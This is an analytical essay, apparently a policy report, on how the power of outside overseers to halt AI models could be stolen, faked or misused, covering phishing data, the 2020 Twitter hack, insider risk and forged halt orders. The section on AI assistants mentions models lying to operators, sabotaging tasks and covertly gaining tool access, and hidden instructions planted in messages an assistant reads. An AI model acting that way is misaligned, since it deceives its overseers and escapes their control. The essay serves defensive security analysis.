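The data have other limits. Contributors vary from year to year, so a change in the figures may partly reflect who supplied the records. Verizon also collected more material in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns this year, and it acknowledges that very common types of breach, such as ransomware, may be overrepresented. Verizon does not know the victim's size in 15,006 of the 22,625 breaches, which makes it hard to compare large organisations with small ones.

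Verizon counts an event as a breach only when an unauthorised person has obtained data. An attack that damages or blocks a system without obtaining data is an "incident". If an intruder used a regulator's login to halt a model and read nothing, the event would not appear in the breach figures. Most intruders would probably see some confidential data along the way, but the headline percentages mainly measure theft of information, and those who want to steal a company's files may not be the same people who want to stop its AI model.

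### How often organisations are attacked

Measuring how common breaches are requires asking organisations that had none as well as those that did. The British government does this every year. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 about the previous twelve months. The survey samples organisations at random and aims to represent businesses of all sizes, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

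| Size of business | Number surveyed | Any breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1,154 | 42% | 17% |
| Small | 507 | 46% | 24% |
| Medium | 296 | 65% | 41% |
| Large | 155 | 69% | 48% |
| All | 2,112 | 43% | 19% |

These rates are less alarming than they look, because the survey's "breach or attack" is far broader than Verizon's "breach". It includes attempts that never got past the defences, so a business that noticed a fraudulent email can count as affected. Of the affected businesses, 51% experienced only phishing. Phishing also dominates cyber crime, a narrower category based on legal definitions, and only 3% of all businesses were victims of any other kind of cyber crime.

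The survey category closest to an intrusion into an overseer's systems is unauthorised access to files or networks by people outside the organisation. DSIT found this in 1% of businesses and 3% of large ones. The figure for large businesses is imprecise because 3% of 155 is about five firms, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. Both figures may also miss intrusions that firms reported under another heading, such as ransomware or the takeover of an email account, and they exclude intrusions that firms haven't discovered.

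The same survey puts the annual rate for a large business at 69% or 3%, depending on what one counts. An opponent of outside overseers could accurately quote the first figure, and a supporter the second. The 3% figure is a much better starting point for estimating how often an override right would be stolen, because an attacker gains nothing from an email that a duty officer deletes.

Larger organisations may report more attacks because they have more employees and computers to attack and are more attractive targets. They are also better at noticing attacks, and DSIT suggests that weaker monitoring may partly explain the lower rates among small firms. If so, a small overseer with few security staff might report fewer intrusions than a large one without being any safer.

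The survey's figures on precautions are not very reassuring about the organisations that might become overseers or supply them. DSIT found that 73% of businesses restrict administrators' rights but only 47% use two-factor authentication. Among large businesses, 48% review the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 15% of all businesses.

### From an average firm to an overseer

There are reasons to adjust these rates both up and down before applying them to a regulator that can halt an AI model.

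An attacker who breaks into an organisation does not necessarily reach its best-guarded accounts. Most of the firms in the survey's 3% presumably lost control of something less important than their equivalent of a halt button. If the regulator keeps its console logins on separate machines, an attacker who gets into the press office may never reach them. For this reason, the yearly chance of losing an override right should be well below the chance of any intrusion.

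However, an organisation that can stop a leading AI model would interest foreign intelligence services, unlike the average business. Verizon attributes close to 15% of breaches to state-affiliated attackers. In utilities, which include power and water companies, espionage was a motive in 71% of breaches. Bulk collection of records from espionage campaigns may inflate that share, but it shows how different the attackers can be when the target is important infrastructure. An overseer would probably face opponents more like those of a power company than those of a small shop, and they can spend months working their way from the press officer's access to the duty officer's.

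The second adjustment seems harder to dismiss, because separate machines and short lists of administrators protect an overseer only if it has them.

 The size of either adjustment is a guess, though, and no survey of AI overseers exists to settle it.

AI may also be making these attacks easier. Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyze records of 793 people or groups that Anthropic had acted against for misusing its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 different techniques. Nearly all of these were well known, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique found in at most one known piece of malware. Verizon's analysts concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers use known methods faster and at greater scale. They warned that this finding might be out of date by publication, since by April 2026 experts were worried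 about AI's results in finding and exploiting software flaws. If defenders already need 43 days to fix a known flaw, finding new flaws faster will probably help attackers first.

### Access to a model without power over it

Outside evaluators and contractors who prepare data for a developer may have access to a model but no right to override it. If somebody misuses one of their logins, the incident is evidence about how outsiders' accounts are misused, but it isn't an example of someone stealing the power to halt a model.

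An attacker who steals an evaluator's login may be able to use it to gain further access. If the developer keeps evaluators' accounts on the same network as engineers' accounts, the attacker can look for an engineer's credentials and work towards the systems that control the model. If the evaluators work in a separate environment with no route to those systems, the attacker has to find a flaw in the separation first.

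The formal list of overseers doesn't cover all of the developer's exposure to theft. For example, a testing contractor who isn't on the list may have an account that is poorly isolated from the override controls, and a thief might use that account to gain override rights.

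## Staff who are deceived or bribed

An attacker could telephone a duty officer, claim to be from the IT department and ask for her login. If that failed, he could offer her money. Neither approach requires a software flaw, and if either worked, he would not have to steal the press officer's password and then work his way across the regulator's network to a duty officer's account. Deceptive messages were the first known step in 16% of the breaches Verizon analysed.

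### Counting people instead of organisations

Suppose the hypothetical regulator has six duty officers and eight helpdesk staff who can reset the officers' passwords, and the developer has four account administrators who can issue the officers new logins. The regulator counts as one overseer, but an attacker who wants to reach the console can try to deceive or bribe any of these eighteen people, and may need to succeed with only one. Adding a second regulator with two officers and a two-person helpdesk would double the number of outside overseers but give the attacker only four more people to target.

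Assistants belong on the list too. If the director's assistant reads her email and sends messages in her name, he can order the developer to halt the model, and anyone who deceives him can get that order sent. Job titles are a poor guide to who holds an override right. The defender has to ask what each person could do with their present access and what they could get a colleague to do. The answer also depends on the procedure. For example, deceiving one person isn't enough if every halt needs two people's approval.

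Security specialists call people with authorised access *insiders*. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That includes both officials who are tricked and officials who take bribes, but the two cases need different defences. A deceived official wants to keep the attacker out, so a timely warning can help her, as can a login device that won't work on a fake website. Identity checks don't stop a bribed official, because she is who she claims to be and logs in from her own laptop.

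### Eight months of test emails

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) examines how often employees fall for phishing emails, using 2023 data on 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent them simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds, using ten different messages, and recorded who clicked on the link.

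In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. The share who had clicked at least once rose steadily to 56% by the eighth month.

| Test emails an employee clicked on | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| At least one | 56% |
| At least two | 25.9% |
| At least three | 9.8% |
| At least four | 3.5% |

The risk that someone is deceived grows with each attempt. An attacker who fails can write again, and people who ignored the first email may click on a later one. Hundreds of employees avoided seven test emails and clicked on the eighth. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If six duty officers act independently and each has a 10% chance of clicking, a typical rate for one email, the chance that at least one clicks is a little under half.

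Click rates varied widely with the content of the email. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on an email about a suspended Outlook account, a familiar kind of phishing, while almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker might therefore have more success emailing a duty officer about her leave than about her password.

Keeping a few careless people away from the console would not solve the problem. If every employee had been equally likely to fall for a given email, the click rates for the ten messages imply that nearly two-thirds would have clicked at least once. In fact 56% did, which suggests that some people were more susceptible than others. But even if the medical centre had dismissed everyone who clicked three times or more, it would have kept the 46% of its staff who clicked once or twice.

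A record of repeated clicks is also hard to interpret. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) explains that such data mix people who are consistently vulnerable with people whose behaviour is changing, and that the results depend on which kinds of persuasion each employee happened to meet and in what order. A regulator that chose duty officers for their clean records might mostly be choosing people who had received less convincing emails.

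### How little the training helped

The medical centre randomly assigned its employees to five groups. When people in four of the groups clicked on a test email, they saw one of four kinds of training page. The fifth, a control group, saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The effect was statistically significant, but far smaller than the difference in click rates between the Outlook email and the vacation email.

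This is partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who saw one but didn't finish it. The exercise may work, or conscientious people may be more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid suspicious links. The centre's compulsory annual course did no better, since how recently employees had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked.

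Other trials had similar results. Ho and colleagues cite one by Lain and colleagues that followed 14,000 corporate employees for 15 months and found no benefit from training of this kind, and some evidence of harm. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical defences, such as hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. This advice is sensible for an overseer too, though these tools do not prevent bribery.

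### Why a click is not a compromise

The links that staff clicked at the medical centre were harmless tests. After an official clicks on a real phishing link, several more things usually have to go wrong before the regulator loses control of its override right. The official must type her password into the fake page or run a program it offers her. The attacker must get past any second proof of identity. The account must carry the override right or lead to one that does, and he must use it before anyone stops him. Ho and colleagues measured only clicks and acknowledge that people might behave differently at the next step. The 56% is therefore well above the chance that an official gives away a usable login.

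The test emails also reached staff more easily than real ones would. The centre had set its email system to let them through, and when staff set up that exception incorrectly for one group in each of two months, the system quarantined nearly all of the messages. A real attacker has to get past such filters, and if he writes to many people at once, one of them may report him. Duty officers who know they guard something important might also be more careful than the average hospital employee, although the experiment provides no evidence either way.

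In other respects the experiment probably understates the danger. The emails were templates from a commercial training library, and the centre sent only one a month. An attacker with six known targets could study each of them, mention a real colleague or meeting, and follow up by phone. The emails also date from 2023, before attackers could use today's AI models to help with research and writing. These differences make it unsafe to apply the 10% to a regulator, even as a click rate.

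### Twitter, July 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers took over some of the best-known accounts on Twitter (now X). Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) describes how people with no special powers helped them do it.

1. The attackers telephoned a small number of employees and tricked them into giving up their credentials. They also got past the company's two-factor protections.
2. Some of these employees could not use the tools that manage accounts. Their logins still opened internal systems, where the attackers learned how the company worked.
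3. With that knowledge the attackers picked out and deceived further employees, who did have the tools.
4. They used those employees' credentials to target 130 accounts. They tweeted from 45, read the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven.

The targeted Twitter accounts included those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. According to *Twitter's Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts* (Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner, 2020), tweets from the hijacked accounts promised to double any Bitcoin that readers sent.

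The attackers had many possible targets at Twitter. Two former employees told Menn, Paul and Satter (2020), in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*, that more than 1,000 employees and contractors could change an account's settings and give control to someone else. Twitter declined to comment on that number, but a spokeswoman confirmed to Robertson and colleagues that 1,500 employees and contractors worked on overseeing accounts, with permissions that included resetting passwords. The two figures may describe slightly different groups, but in either case a count of overseers would list one organisation where more than 1,000 people had access.

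Twitter maintained that it granted access only for valid business reasons. That may well have been true of everyone with access, since a service with 186 million daily users needs many staff to help people who are locked out of their accounts. Least privilege limits what each person can do, but not how many people need the same dangerous right to do their jobs. A regulator that wanted to be able to halt a model at any hour would likewise need enough officers to cover nights, holidays and illness, and each could have a good reason for holding a login.

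Giving fewer employees access may help. In November 2017, a Twitter customer support employee on his last day at work temporarily deleted President Donald Trump's account. Twitter then restricted access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers of 2020 hijacked Biden's account and not Trump's. This is only one comparison, and the attackers may never have tried to hijack Trump's account.

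Twitter's response also caused disruption. To contain the attack, the company stopped many accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords, including accounts that the attackers had not touched. It let many of them tweet again late the same day. A developer that found an intruder using a regulator's login might similarly have to halt its model while it worked out what the intruder had done, so an attacker could cause an outage without issuing a halt command.

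### Staff who know what they are doing

The man who deleted Trump's account acted without an outside attacker, and other Twitter insiders abused their access deliberately. Former employees told Robertson and colleagues that in 2017 and 2018 some contractors made a game of looking up celebrities' personal data, including Beyoncé's approximate location. Some got around the company's logging by inventing a complaint about a celebrity's account and assigning it to themselves, so the log showed a support worker handling a ticket. Twitter's spokeswoman disputed the former employees' description of its controls.

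An official at an overseer could also invent an incident report and then halt a model in response to it. Investigators might eventually find that the incident never happened, but at first the record would make the halt look legitimate.

The evidence of bribery is weaker. An analyst told Menn and colleagues that he had seen references on criminals' forums to "Twitter plugs", meaning cooperative employees, dating back to 2017. But criminals have reasons to exaggerate their connections, and Twitter attributed the 2020 attack to deception. In 2019 the US Justice Department charged two former Twitter employees, alleging that they had used their access to collect data on Saudi critics for Saudi Arabia. Menn and colleagues also report that security experts worry most about lower-paid outside support staff, so an overseer has reason to consider its helpdesk staff as well as the people who operate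 its controls.

Careful vetting reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, as an example of an insider who hid his activities for decades. Terry Childs, the principal network engineer of San Francisco's telecommunications department, used his legitimate access to deny others administrative control over parts of the city's network. His case is closer to the misuse of an override right because he interfered with control of a system instead of taking information from it.

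### Insiders at AI developers

An overseer's staff would add to a risk developers already face. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for developers' reports on models they use internally. One of the two main threats it covers is an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or maliciously modifies a model, perhaps together with a foreign government. Such a person could corrupt the training code or plant harmful examples in the training data, and the damage might carry over into later models before anyone noticed.

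Delaney and colleagues write that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. They cite Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company places such insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards, and says that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made. This admission is probably accurate, since a developer has little reason to make its security sound worse than it is, but it doesn't establish how well other developers are protected.

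The argument for leaving the power to halt or modify a model with the developer alone is weaker if attackers can recruit the developer's own staff. A foreign intelligence service that can already recruit an engineer, who can modify the model, may have little use for a regulator's duty officer, who can only halt it. The officer matters more to an attacker who cannot recruit an engineer or who only wants the model to stop.

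Outsiders can't easily tell how much six more people would add to the risk, because they don't know how many people at the developer already have access. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report roughly how many employees and contractors have each kind of access, from querying an internal model to reaching its weights, and to describe their vetting, their monitoring and any breaches of the security rules. Six officers would be a small addition to a list of 500 engineers but a large one to a list of ten. Even a headcount wouldn't be enough to compare the risks, because the developer can monitor its own engineers but may know nothing about the regulator's helpdesk.

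Delaney and colleagues recommend sending this information to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit a detailed description of the defences. The annex would help a regulator judge whether the developer is secure, but the regulator's own insiders could sell it, even if none of them had the power to halt a model.

### Assistants that are AI models

The director's assistant might soon be an AI model. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US defence and security agencies already give AI models access to sensitive data and restricted networks, and that GenAI.mil, a US military AI service, has more than 1.3 million users. They argue that agencies should treat these models as potential insider threats, because in research settings models have lied to their operators, sabotaged tasks and secretly gained access to restricted tools.

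Their claim that this risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one is too strong. Much of their evidence comes from controlled tests, and they acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a test won't necessarily do so in ordinary use. An agency can also record everything a model does on its systems, whereas it can't record an employee's meeting with a stranger in a bar.

Still, the narrower point is sound. If an official lets an AI assistant read her email and act through her accounts, the assistant can do whatever those accounts allow. An attacker might then deceive the assistant instead of the official, for instance by hiding instructions in a message it will read. The regulator could avoid this by keeping AI assistants off the accounts that can order or carry out a halt. It would also have to keep automated agents off the helpdesk, where one that resets passwords could give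 an attacker a duty officer's login without any human making a mistake.

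## Forged and mistaken orders

An attacker can impersonate an agency's duty officer even if she guards her password and refuses every bribe. If the agency halts models by sending orders to the developer, she may have no console login to steal, and the attacker only needs to send a message that the developer's staff believe and obey.

### From a decision to a halted model

An order goes through four steps, each of which can fail.

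1. **Decision.** An official concludes that a model must stop. She may be wrong, or somebody may have given her false evidence.
2. **Message.** Her agency writes the order and sends it. An attacker can write his own, send it from an official's hijacked account, or alter or block a genuine one.
3. **Verification.** The developer's staff decide whether the order is real and whether the sender has the power to give it. They may accept a forgery, or lose hours doubting a genuine order.
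4. **Execution.** Engineers carry out the order. They may stop the wrong model, or cut off more people than the order covers.

Checking the sender's identity protects only against forged orders. A mistaken order comes from a real official, so it passes even a perfect identity check.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

A US Commerce Department order in June 2026 showed how quickly a genuine order can take effect. It concerned two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards for general use. Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time a government caller gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national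 security threat", but Anthropic left them running.

The company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, the company had disabled both models for all users worldwide by midnight.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied until further notice, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A Reuters report in the Miami Herald adds that he cited a fear that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. He gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood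 the concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, for which it had received only verbal evidence.

The letter restricted access only for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Because the company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones at scale (S&P Global, 2026), it cut off everyone. A forger could exploit the same weakness by asking for a narrow restriction that the developer can only carry out by shutting the model down. Such a request might arouse less suspicion than a demand for a complete shutdown.

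Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The public got Fable back on 30 June, after 18 days. A developer has to verify permissions like these as carefully as orders to halt, because an attacker who wanted to use Mythos could try to forge an addition to the list.

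Anthropic had good reason to believe Lutnick's letter was real. The company had been talking to the government all day, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Outsiders would have found the letter much harder to check. It was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence. Bloomberg did not publish the letter until 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* If someone had sent a cloud host a forged notice on 12 June ordering it to cut Anthropic off, the host would have had no public record to check the notice against.

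### When the order is real but the reason is wrong

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the directive was justified. The company called it a "misunderstanding" and argued that the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

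Accounts of what prompted the letter also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that officials contacted Anthropic after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

None of this suggests that Amazon misled anyone. But an attacker could use the same route by giving false or exaggerated evidence to officials, who would then write the order themselves. Whether he succeeds depends on how many people examine the evidence first. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Officials can therefore issue these letters quickly, but fewer people have a chance to notice bad evidence.

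### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would create a power specifically for halting AI systems. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to:

- stop a system from producing output
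- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

Suspending one account leaves the system running for everyone else, while the other three actions halt it. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or switching to an earlier version.

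The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and a system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

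A developer that violated an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Developers would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and failure to decide would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the developer had an answer. The developer could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

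The bill does not require an order to be in writing, and it contains no rule on how the Secretary must send one, who may sign it, or how the developer can check that it is genuine. The developer would have to confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. That would probably expose a forgery, unless the developer replied to the forger instead, but the model would already have stopped.

The department could fill this gap. The bill would require it, within 180 days of enactment, to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and these could cover authentication. However, the emergency power does not depend on them, so the Secretary could issue orders before the standards were published.

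The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January.

### Obey first or check first?

A developer that checks every order carefully will sometimes let a dangerous model run while it makes telephone calls. One that obeys immediately will sometimes obey a forger. If a check always detects forgeries, it is worth making before the halt when:

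chance of forgery × cost of a wrongful halt > chance the order is genuine × cost of the delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of halt orders are forged, a wrongful halt costs $10 million, and checking an order takes half an hour. Checking saves an average of $500,000 per order by preventing wrongful halts. If half an hour's delay in obeying a genuine order costs $100,000, checking costs an average of $95,000 per order, so the developer should check first. If the model is attacking a power company and the same delay would cost $5 million, the average cost rises to $4.75 million and the developer should obey at once.

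A forger can make an order sound as urgent as he likes, so if the developer's rule is to skip the check in an emergency, forgers will claim an emergency in every order. The developer should therefore look for signs of the emergency in its own records, although a model that hides its actions might leave few.

Another option is to halt the model immediately and then check whether the order is genuine. If the check is quick, a forged order causes only a short outage, because engineers can restart the model. Acting before checking is a poor rule for orders to modify a model, such as an order to remove a safeguard, because users could do serious harm before anyone discovered the forgery.

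Under H.R. 9917, a developer that spent half an hour telephoning the department to verify an order would be unlikely to face a $20 million penalty. The Secretary could impose penalties only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider the developer's good-faith efforts to comply. Still, an employee who receives an order late at night may not want to risk a penalty by delaying to check it.

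### Fake emergency requests from real police accounts

No attacker is known to have halted a leading AI model with a forged order. The closest evidence comes from *emergency data requests*, which let police ask technology companies for a customer's records without the normally required warrant or subpoena when someone may be in immediate danger.

In March 2022 Krebs on Security, a website that reports on computer crime, described how criminals were abusing these requests. They broke into the email accounts and websites of police departments and government agencies, then used genuine official addresses to send internet, telephone and social media companies fraudulent requests for customers' data.

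Criminals continued to send companies fraudulent emergency data requests. In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned companies of a rise in advertisements for the practice. One seller offered government email accounts and stolen subpoena documents, with guidance on using them. Another charged $100 to teach people how to send fake requests. Some criminals told companies that a person would suffer greatly or die unless they handed over the data immediately.

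Krebs on Security (2024) found a seller charging $1,000 to $3,000 per successful data request, with a refund if no data arrived. The seller claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries. Advertisements like this show that criminals expect to find buyers but are poor evidence of how often the fraud works.

Companies do catch some of the fakes. PayPal refused a request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, even though it included a case number and a legal code. Kodex, a firm that screens requests for technology companies, told Krebs that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year, about 30%, failed a second check. Some of these may have come from real officers who made mistakes, so the 30% is not a fraud rate.

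Most of these criminals wanted information, which a company can give away without losing control of its systems. Some of Kodex's potential customers worried that criminals would use fake legal orders to freeze accounts and then seize the money, which is closer to a forged halt. Kodex's founder, Matt Donahue, said a freeze order can also help the sender win trust, because the sender isn't asking for information at first. A forger could likewise try to win a developer's trust by asking it to suspend one user before asking it to stop the whole model.

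Donahue also said he had told CISA more than a dozen times in nine months about compromised US government email addresses it didn't know about. H.R. 9917 would have the Secretary issue halt orders through the head of CISA. A developer shouldn't accept an order just because it came from a government address, though his reports don't mean that CISA's own accounts are insecure.

### Fewer senders, but less practice

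Far fewer bodies can order a model halted than can request customer data. In the second half of 2023, Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests, or about 200 a day. Kodex suspended almost 4,000 law-enforcement users in a year. Only about four government bodies could order a model halted, even if Congress and California enact their current plans. A separate bill, the Frontier Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would not increase the number of bodies, because the Commerce Department can already order a halt.

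So few parties could send a halt order that a developer can learn their names and arrange in advance how to reach them, which Verizon's staff cannot do for every police officer. We therefore can't use the rate of fraud in emergency data requests to estimate how often a forged halt order would succeed.

Rarity also makes halt orders harder to judge. Someone who reviews requests every day learns what a normal one looks like, but before June, nobody at Anthropic had handled an order like Lutnick's, which Bloomberg called unprecedented. The letter is now public, so the next recipient can compare an order with it, but a forger can also copy it.

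A forged halt order would be much harder to hide than the theft of a customer record, because journalists would ask the supposed sender about the outage, and the sender would have good reason to deny ordering it. But the denial might be slow. When Bloomberg asked about the genuine letter in June, a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment. If officials also declined to comment on a forgery, a developer that relied on the press to expose it could keep its model offline longer than necessary.

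### Named senders, call-backs and signed orders

The authority could begin by telling developers exactly who may issue an order. In export law, for example, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allowed only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration to give one type of notice to exporters, or to direct someone else to give it. If the notice was oral, a signed written version had to follow within two working days. A similar rule in H.R. 9917 would let a developer reject orders from anyone else at the department. But an attacker would also know whom to impersonate, so the developer would still need to confirm that the named official sent the order.

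The recipient of an order can check that it is genuine with a *call-back* to a telephone number obtained in advance. A number printed in the order does not help, because a forger would print his own. Replying to an emailed order does not help either, because a thief who controls the official's account can answer. The FBI advises companies that doubt an emergency request to contact both the sender and the authority it supposedly comes from.

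Call-backs work only if somebody answers. Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening, when a government office might be closed. Accounts also differ on who could be reached by phone that day. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and unavailable, while a source close to the company denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Both sides need a phone line that is staffed at all hours and tested before an emergency.

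The FBI also recommends checking for altered logos and signatures and for laws that don't fit the sender. These checks may catch a careless forger, but they can also cast doubt on a genuine order. The Harvard Law Review essay called it odd that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries while restricting foreign nationals in general. A letter about the affair from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), cited the same rule under title 14 of the federal regulations, which covers aviation and space, instead of title 15. A legal error is a reason to call the sender, but not proof that a letter is fake.

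*Digital signatures* are a faster check. The authority keeps a secret key and gives developers a matching public key. Software uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the text of the order. The developer can then use the public key to confirm within seconds that someone signed exactly that text with the secret key. If an attacker changes the model's name or widens the halt, the signature no longer matches. The order should also carry a serial number and a date so that nobody can pass off an old order as new.

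Checking the signature takes seconds, which removes much of the conflict between speed and care. The public or a cloud host could also verify any order the authority published. But the secret key is another credential to protect, and anyone who stole it could sign convincing orders. A developer should still telephone the authority, even after halting the model, because a valid signature proves only that someone used the key.

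## How the risk adds up as overseers are added

Call-backs and signed orders make an overseer's override right harder to misuse, but any overseer could still be compromised. With ten overseers, an attacker has ten targets. A short formula combines each overseer's chance of being compromised in a year into the chance that at least one of them is. Nobody has measured these chances for AI overseers, so the percentages in these calculations are illustrative.

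### Overseers who can each act alone

Suppose each overseer can halt the model alone. Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given overseer within a year. Suppose also that these compromises are *independent*, meaning that whether one overseer is compromised doesn't affect the chance that the others are.

1. The chance that one overseer gets through the year safely is 1 − p.
2. The chance that all n overseers do so is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n.
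3. In every other case an attacker gains at least one override right. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 2%, the formula gives these results:

| Overseers | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Percentage points added by the last overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 63.6% | 0.7 |

At first the risk grows almost linearly with the number of overseers. For a handful of overseers, adding up the individual chances is accurate enough, and gives 20% for ten. This sum is slightly too high because it counts a year with two compromises twice. Growth slows later because a new overseer adds to this figure only in years when the attacker would otherwise have failed against every overseer.

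The flattening is little reassurance, because the average number of compromises per year still rises in proportion to the number of overseers, from 0.2 with ten to 1 with fifty. If each compromise causes a separate outage, the fiftieth overseer adds as many outages, on average, as the first.

The same formula applies to risk over multiple years. An overseer with a 2% chance of being compromised each year has an 18.3% chance of being compromised at least once in ten years, and a group of ten such overseers has an 86.7% chance of at least one compromise in that time. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar point about insiders in an interview with Stanford News (2017), saying that events that are unlikely on any given day become very likely over time.

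### Who joins can matter more than how many

Overseers will not all be equally secure. If their chances are p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of being compromised and an agency with a 5% chance joins it. The chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. If five agencies that were more careful, each with a 0.5% chance, joined instead, the total would be about 3.5%, so together they would add about half as much risk as the one careless agency.

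The developer's own security also affects how bad the addition looks. If the developer had a 5% chance of being compromised and the agency a 1% chance, the total would again be about 6%, but the agency would add only about one percentage point. The argument for leaving the power with the developer alone is therefore strongest when the developer is much harder to compromise than any agency that might join it.

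### Counting privileged staff

The formula can also count people with privileged access instead of organisations. If each has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use an override right, a developer with 300 such people has a 25.9% annual chance of at least one compromise. Adding an agency with 30 more such people would raise that to 28.1%.

The agency adds about two percentage points to a risk that was already large. If only ten people at the developer had privileged access, the same agency would nearly quadruple the risk, from 1.0% to 3.9%.

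The 0.1% may not stay fixed as the staff grows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists his three reasons: common-mode error, where one failure defeats the whole force; social shirking, where guards leave the work to each other; and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported two of the three.

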